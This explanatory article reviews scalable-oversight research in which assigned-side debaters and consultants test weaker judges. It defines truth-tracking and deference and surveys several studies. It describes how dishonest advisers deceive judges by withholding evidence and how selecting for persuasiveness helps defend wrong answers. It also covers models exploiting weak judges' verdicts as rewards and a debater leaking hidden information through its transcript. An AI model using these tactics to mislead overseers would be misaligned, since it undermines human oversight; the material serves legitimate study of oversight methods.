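# Stubborn agents as stress tests for judges in AI oversight

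## What a stubborn agent is and how it tests a judge

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people or weaker AI models can check the work of more capable models. Many of its experiments use a stubborn agent, a model or person kept to one position by an assignment, an instruction or a reward. The agent can change its arguments but not its conclusion. It argues before a judge, the person or model that gives the verdict and usually knows less than the agent. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can tell whether the judge chose it or was persuaded to accept a wrong one.

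In one session from 2023, a judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in an old science-fiction story called "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The two possible answers were that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans or that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge could not read the story and had help only from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which had the full text and instructions to argue for the scapegoat answer and not to concede. The judge asked the model for evidence and asked it to pretend briefly that it was on the other side. After three speeches, the judge put 99% on the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

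Another session on the same question went badly. A human adviser, assigned to defend the answer about the Americans, kept returning to a line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the adviser admitted that the Cubans end up under arrest, but left out that Pashkov had framed them by dropping their invoice in a stolen car. After eleven speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that some evidence might be hidden. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) print both transcripts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and say they cherry-picked them, so the transcripts illustrate what these sessions are like but don't show how often judges go wrong.

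### Why anyone wants a weaker judge

People would like AI models to answer questions that nobody can answer without them. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, gives the example of researchers asking a model which molecules are worth exploring as drugs for a new disease. If the model is unreliable and nobody knows why it answers as it does, its answer is close to useless. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a potential "dependency trap", in which people want AI most where expert judgement is scarce or shaky, but need that same judgement to trust the AI. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, ask whether a limited overseer with far fewer resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system.

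Training makes the problem worse, because developers can use a judge's verdicts as a model's reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for a developer to use its previous model to judge the next one. The judge is then weaker by design, and the new model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly.

Testing such a judge is difficult because the experimenters need questions whose answers they already know, yet the agents must be more capable than the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested giving the agents information that the judge cannot see, so that greater knowledge substitutes for better reasoning. Michael and colleagues used this approach, called information asymmetry, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads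 to More Truthful Answers*. Both teams used hard reading-comprehension questions about stories several thousand words long. It is unclear whether a gap in knowledge has the same effect as a gap in reasoning skill, and Michael and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

### How debate and consultancy run

In the original 2018 debate design, two agents see the same question. Each states an answer, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

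Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of objection until they reach a statement that the judge can assess, and they don't argue about the beaches or the weather. Even here, the rules penalize an agent for changing its position. If Alice had abandoned Alaska halfway and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer.

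Khan and colleagues turned the idea into a fixed procedure for language models. One model defends the correct answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. In each of three rounds, both models read the earlier rounds and then write up to 150 words each at the same time. They may quote the story, and a tool marks every quotation that matches the text exactly. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Michael and colleagues ran their version mostly with people. Their judge gives a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, and may stop at any point or accept a small penalty to hear more.

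In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, defends one answer, and the judge questions the consultant instead of hearing from an opposing debater. Khan and colleagues double the consultant's limit to 300 words per speech so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate. The consultant defends the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong answer in the rest, and the judge is told in the prompt that either is possible. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training by human feedback, in which a rater who cannot check an answer hears only from the model that produced it.

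### The claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one

Debate rests on the idea that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. In their best example, Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it the same way, and they repeat this until only one number remains. The judge can catch the lie with some addition and an easy test of whether that number is prime, even though the judge could never have counted all the primes.

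More generally, they prove that perfect play in debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that can do only quick calculations). PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof needs a judge who gets the last, simple step right every time, and real judges may not. It also matters who the judge is when Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They write that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter, and in comparing debate with a related method, they say that debate relies on it being true "given a human judge". The claim is therefore an assumption about judges. Two people can hear the same lie and the same refutation, and one accepts the refutation while the other still believes the lie because it fits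 what they already believed. Irving and colleagues worry about this, and about debates too long or too technical for a person to follow.

Theorists have since worked on other parts of the argument. The 2018 framework needed an honest debater with an unrealistic amount of computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which a feasible amount is enough. This helps the honest debater but does not make the judge any harder to fool. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) instead considered a judge who draws perfect conclusions from evidence but will hear only a limited number of facts. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, an honest debater can reveal them all and the debate reaches the truth. With fewer turns, the debate is no longer guaranteed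 to reach the truth, even though the judge reasons perfectly.

In a small 2018 experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest agent and a liar, who both saw the whole image, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. With the debate, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, but only 74.4% when the liar could adapt its lie to the pixels. At least in this game, stubbornness handicaps a liar, so a judge who copes with a liar tied to one story may do worse against one who can change it.

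### What holds the agent to its position

In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, both agents choose what to argue, so neither has to lie. They assigned one agent to lie only for their experiments, partly because human debaters might otherwise both prefer to be honest. Most stubborn agents exist for the same reason, because an experimenter wants to see a false position defended properly and can't count on anyone choosing to defend it.

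The most common way to make an agent stubborn is to give it an *assigned side*. The experimenter chooses the answer the agent must defend, often at random, so the same agent could have been told to argue the opposite. Michael and colleagues tell GPT-4 that it may give up smaller claims in a debate but that "it is extremely important that you never cede your initial answer". Khan and colleagues remind their consultant that winning matters more than absolute honesty. Random assignment doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the experimenter can fairly compare how the judge treats agents defending right and wrong answers.

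An *instruction* can instead tell the agent to oppose what someone else says, without assigning it a particular answer to defend. The old human example is the devil's advocate, who is appointed to argue against a proposal whether or not they disagree with it. A newer example is a challenger told to dispute every verdict. The side such an agent takes depends on what someone else said first, and this skews the test. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a challenger who disputes every verdict argues for the wrong side 80% of the time.

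A *reward* can make an agent stubborn without anyone telling it what to say. Kenton and colleagues have one player, Alice, solve a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticise the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice should win. Alice's reward is the share of votes she receives, and Bob's is one minus that share, so if she gets six votes, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25. Bob therefore gets more when the judge rejects her solution, even if it is correct. One version of his prompt asks him to confirm correct solutions, which conflicts with his reward whenever Alice is right. How strongly the reward affects Bob's behaviour depends on how much he has been trained, and at the first step he is only a model following a prompt.

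Some researchers object to forced advocacy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose whether to agree with an answer, then hold it to that choice. They point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. A member of Bowman's audience similarly objected that scientists get at the truth through peer review, where authors believe what they claim. Bowman replied that one can usually assume that people believe what they argue for, but that he does not want to assume this about language models. He thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, was the closer comparison.

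Assigning wrong answers also helps reveal whether a judge is simply trusting the model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical scheme called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored over 90% without providing any oversight.

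### Telling good judgement from mere agreement

A little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose there are two possible answers and one advocate. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts the advocate's answer when the advocate is right, and *b* the probability that the judge accepts it when the advocate is wrong. With a right advocate the judge is correct by accepting, which happens with probability *a*. With a wrong advocate the judge is correct by refusing, which happens with probability 1 − *b*. If each case makes up half of the sessions, then

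accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Khan and colleagues score consultancy in this way, averaging over the two assignments. The difference *a* − *b* is the judge's **truth-tracking**, or how much being right helps an advocate win. The average (*a* + *b*)/2 is the judge's **deference**, or how often the judge accepts advocates, whether or not they are right. Accuracy depends only on truth-tracking, not on deference.

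Suppose two judges each sit through 200 sessions, half with an advocate who is right and half with one who is wrong. The trusting judge accepts 90% of the right advocates and 60% of the wrong ones, while the cautious judge accepts 65% and 35%. Both have an accuracy of 65% and a truth-tracking score of 30 points, but deference is 75% for the trusting judge and 50% for the cautious one. Both make 70 mistakes. The trusting judge accepts 60 falsehoods and rejects 10 truths, while the cautious judge makes 35 mistakes of each kind. This difference matters a lot to anyone who plans to train a model on these verdicts, because every accepted falsehood rewards the model for saying something false.

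| Judge | *a* | *b* | Truth-tracking | Deference | Accuracy if advocates are right half the time | Accuracy if advocates are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| Cautious | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The last column is OpenTrust again. When advocates are mostly right, the judge who accepts everything scores highest. An even split between right and wrong advocates removes that advantage, so blind deference scores badly in consultancy, as Recchia and colleagues note. They also point out that a test with an even split can miss the temptation to defer that matters in practice, because real overseers will often know that a model is usually right, and this knowledge may be what makes them defer.

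Deference is a useful measure when a judge hears a single advocate. In a debate between two equally able agents, accepting one side means rejecting the other, so *b* equals 1 − *a*, deference is always 50% and therefore uninformative, and truth-tracking is just twice the accuracy minus one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a similar measure, the agent score difference. It is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to a truthful agent's answer, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to a lying agent's answer. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29. It is the same for 0.4 and 0.3, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the plain difference falls from 20 percentage points to 10. In practice, they use squared errors instead of logarithms, and their formula then simplifies to exactly twice the plain difference.

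### Two limits of any such test

A judge can resist a stubborn agent by ignoring its arguments. Suppose a judge forms an opinion from the question alone, is right 60% of the time, and disregards everything the advocate says. This judge accepts 60% of right advocates and 40% of wrong ones, and so gets a truth-tracking score of 20 points without using the arguments. The example is realistic, since the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 60% on their questions without help. A truth-tracking score should therefore be reported alongside the judge's unaided score.

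The flip rate is the share of verdicts a judge changes after being challenged. A low flip rate doesn't necessarily indicate a good judge, because a judge who can never be corrected has a flip rate of zero. Suppose two judges each get 70 of 100 verdicts right, and a challenger disputes all of them. The first never changes a verdict and still has 70 right. The second corrects 20 of the 30 errors and spoils 5 of the 70 correct verdicts, so it has a flip rate of 25% and ends with 85 right. An evaluation should therefore count corrective flips, towards the right answer, separately from corrupting flips, away from it. This matters wherever people can appeal, for instance against an automated moderation decision. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that none of the language models tested was consistently robust or corrective under pressure.

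The other limit is that a judge's failure is stronger evidence than a judge's success. If a judge accepts a well-argued falsehood, there is a weakness somewhere, though it may be in the question rather than the judge. For one story in the data of Michael and colleagues, both of the answers offered were wrong. If the judge rejects the falsehood, that shows only that this opponent failed to persuade the judge. Irving and colleagues reasoned that honesty is the best strategy if the honest agent beats *any* liar, but no experiment includes every liar. Michael and colleagues admit that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early, and that reading the transcripts would hardly reveal such strategies. Khan and colleagues found that the same judge did worse as consultants became more persuasive. A language model trained to be honest may also not lie as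 well as it could when prompted to, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that their whole benchmark depends on its doing so.

The test also checks only the judge's verdict. Holland and colleagues analyse a debate in which one agent makes a long series of numerical reports, each of which must be accurate only to within a small tolerance. The agent can win with a true claim, so the judge's verdict is correct. But it can also adjust its reports within that tolerance so that the transcript leaks information about a different matter, which the judge is not checking. The amount leaked can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

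## One adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time

The two sessions about Pashkov's guns are among 413 that Michael and colleagues collected at New York University between February and August 2023. Julian Michael later said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that this was the first study to compare debate with consultancy. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates between people and in 74% of the consultancies with a human adviser. We can learn more about judges from the consultancies by separating the honest advisers from the dishonest ones.

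### Judging a story from someone else's quotations

The questions came from QuALITY. The team kept only questions that most readers got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds and that every reader got right with unlimited time. Judges could rarely guess the answers in advance. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right, so almost any success they had in identifying the right answer must have come from the session itself.

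Nineteen people took turns arguing and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. A consultant could write 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 characters of verified quotation. Human consultants revealed an average of about 6% of the story per session. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct. A dishonest consultant therefore couldn't force the judge to guess by staying silent, because the judge would have taken silence as a sign that the answer was wrong.

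Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every time they asked to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1, and one who ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer would score below −6. In human consultancies, judges were right three times in four but averaged −1.24, which is worse than if they had always said 50% and stopped at once, because they were overconfident and lost points for extra rounds. The average in human debates was −0.89.

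The team also ran both formats with GPT-4 doing the arguing. The intervals below are the usual approximation from the sample sizes.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 78–90% |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 65–83% |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 69–87% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 71–89% |

### How dishonest advisers won

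Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges accepted it in 74% of sessions, so they were more accurate when GPT-4 was lying. Judges' overall accuracy with human consultants was also 74%, so if the sessions split evenly, they must have accepted the right answer from honest human consultants about 88% of the time.

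From these numbers, we can calculate that truth-tracking was 61 points for GPT-4 and 48 for human consultants, while deference was about 44% for GPT-4 and 64% for the humans. Judges trusted the humans more than the model, but were worse at telling which humans to trust.

Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge could tell GPT-4 was on the wrong side by catching it in a clumsy lie or getting it to make a good case for the other answer. An honest GPT-4 gave the judge no such sign, so the judge's doubts remained. GPT-4 was also poor at finding evidence. It quoted about 170 of the 500 characters it was allowed per round, while people quoted about 400, and a quarter of what it quoted in consultancies was text it had already quoted.

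Dishonest human consultants won mostly by leaving out evidence. In 52% of the 25 or so wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and nobody else in the session could supply it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. The team infers that more skilful arguers would improve debate and make consultancy worse. That is plausible, although the team acknowledges that dishonest debaters would become more skilful too.

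In regular meetings, the participants discussed what had gone wrong, and their advice shows how hard the judge's job was. They warned that asking a consultant for evidence on the other side might not work, since a liar can say there isn't any. They recommended asking for a longer version of a particular quotation, or building the strongest case for the opposing answer and making the consultant try to disprove it. Dishonest consultants learned to seem cooperative, especially once the judge grew suspicious.

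### How firm the numbers are

The ten-point accuracy gap between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 21 points. No other difference in accuracy among the four conditions was statistically significant. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for making all six would require a p-value below 0.01. However, the team had expected the comparison between debate and consultancy to matter before they saw the data.

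The conditions also weren't properly randomised. The team added consultancy in June and the AI debaters in July, and the pool of participants changed over those months. That could have skewed the comparison, because some judges were much more accurate than others. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they heard. After the team adjusted for who was judging, the p-value was 0.0487, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

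The claim about skill is weaker still. Going from GPT-4 to people raised accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six in consultancy. The two trends differ by 12 points, but samples of this size leave an uncertainty of about 16 points either way. The difference in successful lies, 40% against 13%, is much harder to explain by chance, even with only some 40 or 50 dishonest sessions of each kind. So the study's evidence that a better liar fools the judge more often is stronger than its evidence that debate solves the problem.

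### When the adviser picks its own side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the people with language models, which let them run about five million model calls over nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three tasks, an article was hidden from the judge, much as the story was in the 2023 study. In five others, on subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, nothing was hidden, so the adviser's only advantage was ability. The ninth used questions with images.

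For each question, the team ran consultancy twice, once with the adviser arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Debate beat this form of consultancy on every kind of task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. When the task included an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

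Some judges could not use good arguments. The team read 12 logic debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the wrong answer, and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's faulty logic. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. Shortening the sessions from three rounds to one made no significant difference in debate or consultancy.

The more revealing test was *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. The team drew these cases from sessions it had already run, by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and keeping the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave. Gemini's own answers were right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

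The adviser convinced judges about equally well whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In *open debate*, where a second model argues against the first model's preferred answer, judges did slightly worse when the first model was right and much better when it was wrong.

Because of a bug, an early version of the analysis used the judge model's own answer to decide which side the adviser would have picked. The corrected plots show higher judge accuracy in open consultancy, according to a note in the online post of the same title. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges are more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. Choosing a format by accuracy alone would therefore favor open consultancy, even though the judge barely notices the adviser's mistakes in that format.

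Kenton and colleagues point out that the questions Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong were probably harder than average, which complicates the comparison between right and wrong choices. The judge may have believed the adviser partly because the question was difficult. Assigned consultancy avoids this problem because the judge sees the same question with the adviser arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one.

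### What deference does to a training signal

Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a judge accepts its answer. The model answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of the answers it argues for, whether right or wrong. The developer then rewards 756 right answers and 144 wrong ones. Because the judge's deference is 90% and truth-tracking is zero, 16% of the rewarded answers are wrong, the same share as before judging.

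If the judge in a debate accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it rewards 672 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so the share of rewarded answers that are wrong falls to 11%. But this judge is right on only 75% of the questions, compared with 77% for the deferential judge. These numbers are invented, but Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern.

With the deferential judge, a wrong answer earns as much reward on average as a right one. The model therefore has no incentive to correct its mistakes, but it does have one to become more agreeable or confident if that raises the 90%. The team therefore warns that consultancy with weak judges risks amplifying a model's errors. They didn't train any models, so this remains a prediction, but it is hard to see what would lead the model towards the truth if the judge doesn't.

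### Is it an unfair baseline?

Many researchers have criticized the rule of assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline for that reason. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue more sharply that finding debate better than consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time, which few people would have doubted.

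In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed a stronger rival to debate. The adviser chooses its side and is trained to be as convincing as possible, and its choice is then taken as the answer. Suppose that on some question the best case for the truth convinces the judge 60% of the time and the best case for the falsehood 50% of the time. With a randomly assigned adviser, the judge is right 55% of the time. But an adviser that wants to win and knows these odds will always argue for the truth, so its choice is right every time, even though the truth has only a small advantage.

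If the falsehood is instead more convincing by the same margin, random assignment gives 45% and the trained adviser is always wrong. One commenter on the post doubts that truth has any such advantage when an adviser faces no opponent. The commenter could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one of them might accept it.

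One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments also replied that the even split was meant to make accuracies comparable, so that no judge could score well just by deferring to a model that is usually right. The researcher added that nobody intended to answer real questions this way, and that open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate in which the models also choose their answers. Roger accepted that the even split makes sense for researchers trying to get debate to work.

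He also gave a 70% chance that his trained version would beat debate on the QuALITY questions. Kenton and colleagues did not settle whether it would, because their adviser was not trained to persuade and they scored the judge's verdict rather than the adviser's choice.

### A different metric

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wanted to replace judge accuracy with their agent score difference. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 argued for answers. Some of the Claude models also had a calculator. The table shows half of each agent score difference, which is the difference in the judge's probabilities.

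| What the judge hears | Advantage of arguing for the truth | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 points | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 61 points | 81% |
| Consultancy, with questions | 14–18 points | 57–59% |
| Debate | 68–71 points | 84–86% |

The last column follows from the middle one by the formula for accuracy under an even split. So the new metric, as the team computes it, ranks these formats exactly as a judge's average probability on the right answer would if advisers were wrong half the time. The change of emphasis is useful because the metric measures what a format rewards, regardless of how often today's models are honest. But consultancy still looks weak, scoring far below a judge who hears nothing.

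The team concludes that questioning the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the formats also used different instructions. The consultant was told that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct. The agents giving a single argument got a milder prompt, which asked them to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. Some of the drop from 61 points to 18 or fewer could come from that difference in wording, but a test with one judge model and 100 questions can't show how much.

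### A weak rival, but still a test

The complaint is valid when consultancy is treated as an alternative to debate. A developer choosing between the two would not make an adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so debate's win over such an adviser is weak evidence about which format to adopt.

This objection matters much less when consultancy is used as a stress test. To test whether a judge can tell a true case from a false one, we have to show the judge both. The new metric needs both because it compares an agent's score on each side. Roger's scheme also needs both because it is safe only where the truth is easier to argue for, and assigned consultancy is a way to find out where that is.

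The opposite objection, that the stress test is too easy for the judge, is stronger. Advisers who defend an answer they don't believe may lie badly, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the adviser had chosen than against wrong answers it had been given. They suggest that harder questions may explain this, but sincere errors may also be more convincing. Either way, a judge's score against assigned wrong answers probably overstates its ability.

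### Where later work leaves these results

The 2023 figures for GPT-4 are out of date because they describe a model that could hardly find fresh quotations and lied badly. The figures for human liars are a better guide to capable models, and Khan and colleagues' results with persuasion-optimised advisers soon supported this. Researchers still use the format. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy in judging COVID-19 claims fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) again assigns its consultants a side.

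Recchia and colleagues dropped the even split between right and wrong answers and told people that the model, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers before questioning the model helped people when it was wrong, but did not help overall.

Elasky and colleagues ran the fairest comparison so far of debate and open consultancy, using much newer models on programming and logic puzzles. Their scoring gave equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by always agreeing. Judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate in three of five pairings of arguer and judge, and debate made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and left the rate at which they rejected right ones about the same. Debate can therefore beat consultancy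 even when the adviser isn't forced to lie, though only with some judges. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judges checked less of the work themselves when there was a critic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had done its own checking in at least two-thirds of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in less than a third of them with a critic present.

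## Two opposed debaters made steadily more persuasive

GPT-4 argued so poorly in the 2023 sessions at New York University that we can learn little from them about how judges cope with models that argue well. A few months later, Khan and colleagues gradually made models more persuasive, had them argue for right and wrong answers, and measured how often the judge was right. Judges became more accurate as pairs of debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive.

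### The reading task and the quote checker

The questions again came from QuALITY, and only the debaters could read the stories. The stories were science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the judges were unlikely to have read them.

The three-round debates limited each speech to 150 words because AI judges preferred longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse. The judges also tended to favor an answer based on whether it came first or second, so the team had them judge every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

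Debaters tagged their quotations, and the checking program, which ignored capitals and punctuation, labelled any that didn't match the story as unverified. Under the team's first instructions, the AI judge believed unverified quotes as readily as real ones, so the team rewrote them to insist on verified quotes. They then changed the labels on 150 questions to test the judge. It followed the labels even when they were false, so its accuracy was high when the quotes of the debater arguing for the wrong answer were marked unverified, and low when the other debater's were.

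### How to make a debater more persuasive

The main method was *best-of-N selection*, in which the model writes N drafts of a speech and only the most convincing one enters the debate. The team rated the drafts with GPT-4-Turbo, which, like the judge, couldn't see the story. It read each draft next to a dummy reply, in which the opponent merely insisted on being right, and estimated the probability that the speaker's answer was correct. The team kept the draft with the highest estimate. GPT-4-Turbo wasn't told which answer was correct, so this method selects only for persuasiveness. The team also had a second model criticise a draft so that the debater could rewrite it, but this helped less than choosing among 16 drafts.

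To measure persuasiveness, the team held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3). Paired debaters argued 291 questions twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The team converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

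1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means winning 76% of the time.

The team also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers, because an overall rating can't show whether greater persuasiveness helps the judge find the correct answer. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy depends only on the gap between these two ratings. If better arguing raised both by 150 points, the judge would be no more accurate. But debaters had higher ratings when arguing correct answers, and the gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

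### What the judges scored

For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16 selection. The AI judge was also GPT-4-Turbo. The last column converts accuracy into truth-tracking.

| Judge | Help | Accuracy | Truth-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 48% | −4 points |
| AI | Consultancy | 54% | 8 points |
| AI | Debate | 76% | 52 points |
| Human | None | 60% | 20 points |
| Human | Consultancy | 78% | 56 points |
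| Human | Debate | 88% | 76 points |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and AI judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for the human judges but only 6 for the AI judge.

The AI judge got so little from consultancy because it accepted almost everything the consultants argued. It agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). A judge with a deference of 90% and a truth-tracking score of 8 points would accept 94% of the right consultants and 86% of the wrong ones. People were also easier to mislead in consultancy than in debate, but they were much better than the AI judge at telling right consultants from wrong ones.

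The human figures come from 953 verdicts by 21 paid judges on only 47 questions. The AI figures in the table come from the same 47 questions, although debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the size of the human gain is uncertain. Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when people only read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). People were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, which surprised the team.

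People's confidence was informative too. When they only read the debate transcript, the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. The AI judge was overconfident, and when the answers swapped places, it sometimes reversed a verdict it had given with more than 98% confidence.

### Why better arguing hurt in consultancy

Part of the contrast between the two formats follows from arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of all consultants, half of whom are wrong. Even if it accepts every right one, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. In general, when deference *d* is above one half, the highest possible accuracy is 3/2 − *d*. If the consultant always wins, the judge's accuracy is therefore 50%. Khan and colleagues added this point to their data when they drew the line of best fit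 for consultancy. Debate between equally able opponents has no such limit, because whenever one debater wins, the other loses.

So accuracy can be expected to fall once consultants become persuasive enough. The more informative finding is that selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, while choosing among many drafts lets them discover deceptive ways to defend wrong ones. The difference may also arise because models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded instead. Choosing the most persuasive draft would tend to remove those concessions, and with them an easy clue for the judge.

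Arnesen and colleagues found no such decline when they used a less trusting judge. They retrained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts until it no longer leaned towards believing consultants, and then trained consultants to persuade it. The consultants' success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. This suggests that much of the earlier decline came from the earlier judge's deference. However, these consultants never won much more than half the time, so we don't know how a much more persuasive one would have affected the same judge's accuracy.

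The upward trend in debate also has weaknesses. The choice of model affected persuasiveness most, and a model that argues better probably also understands the story better, so the trend mixes persuasion with reading ability. Arnesen and colleagues call the trend ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4, which matter most for predicting what stronger models would do. The trend was also weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, chose the drafts.

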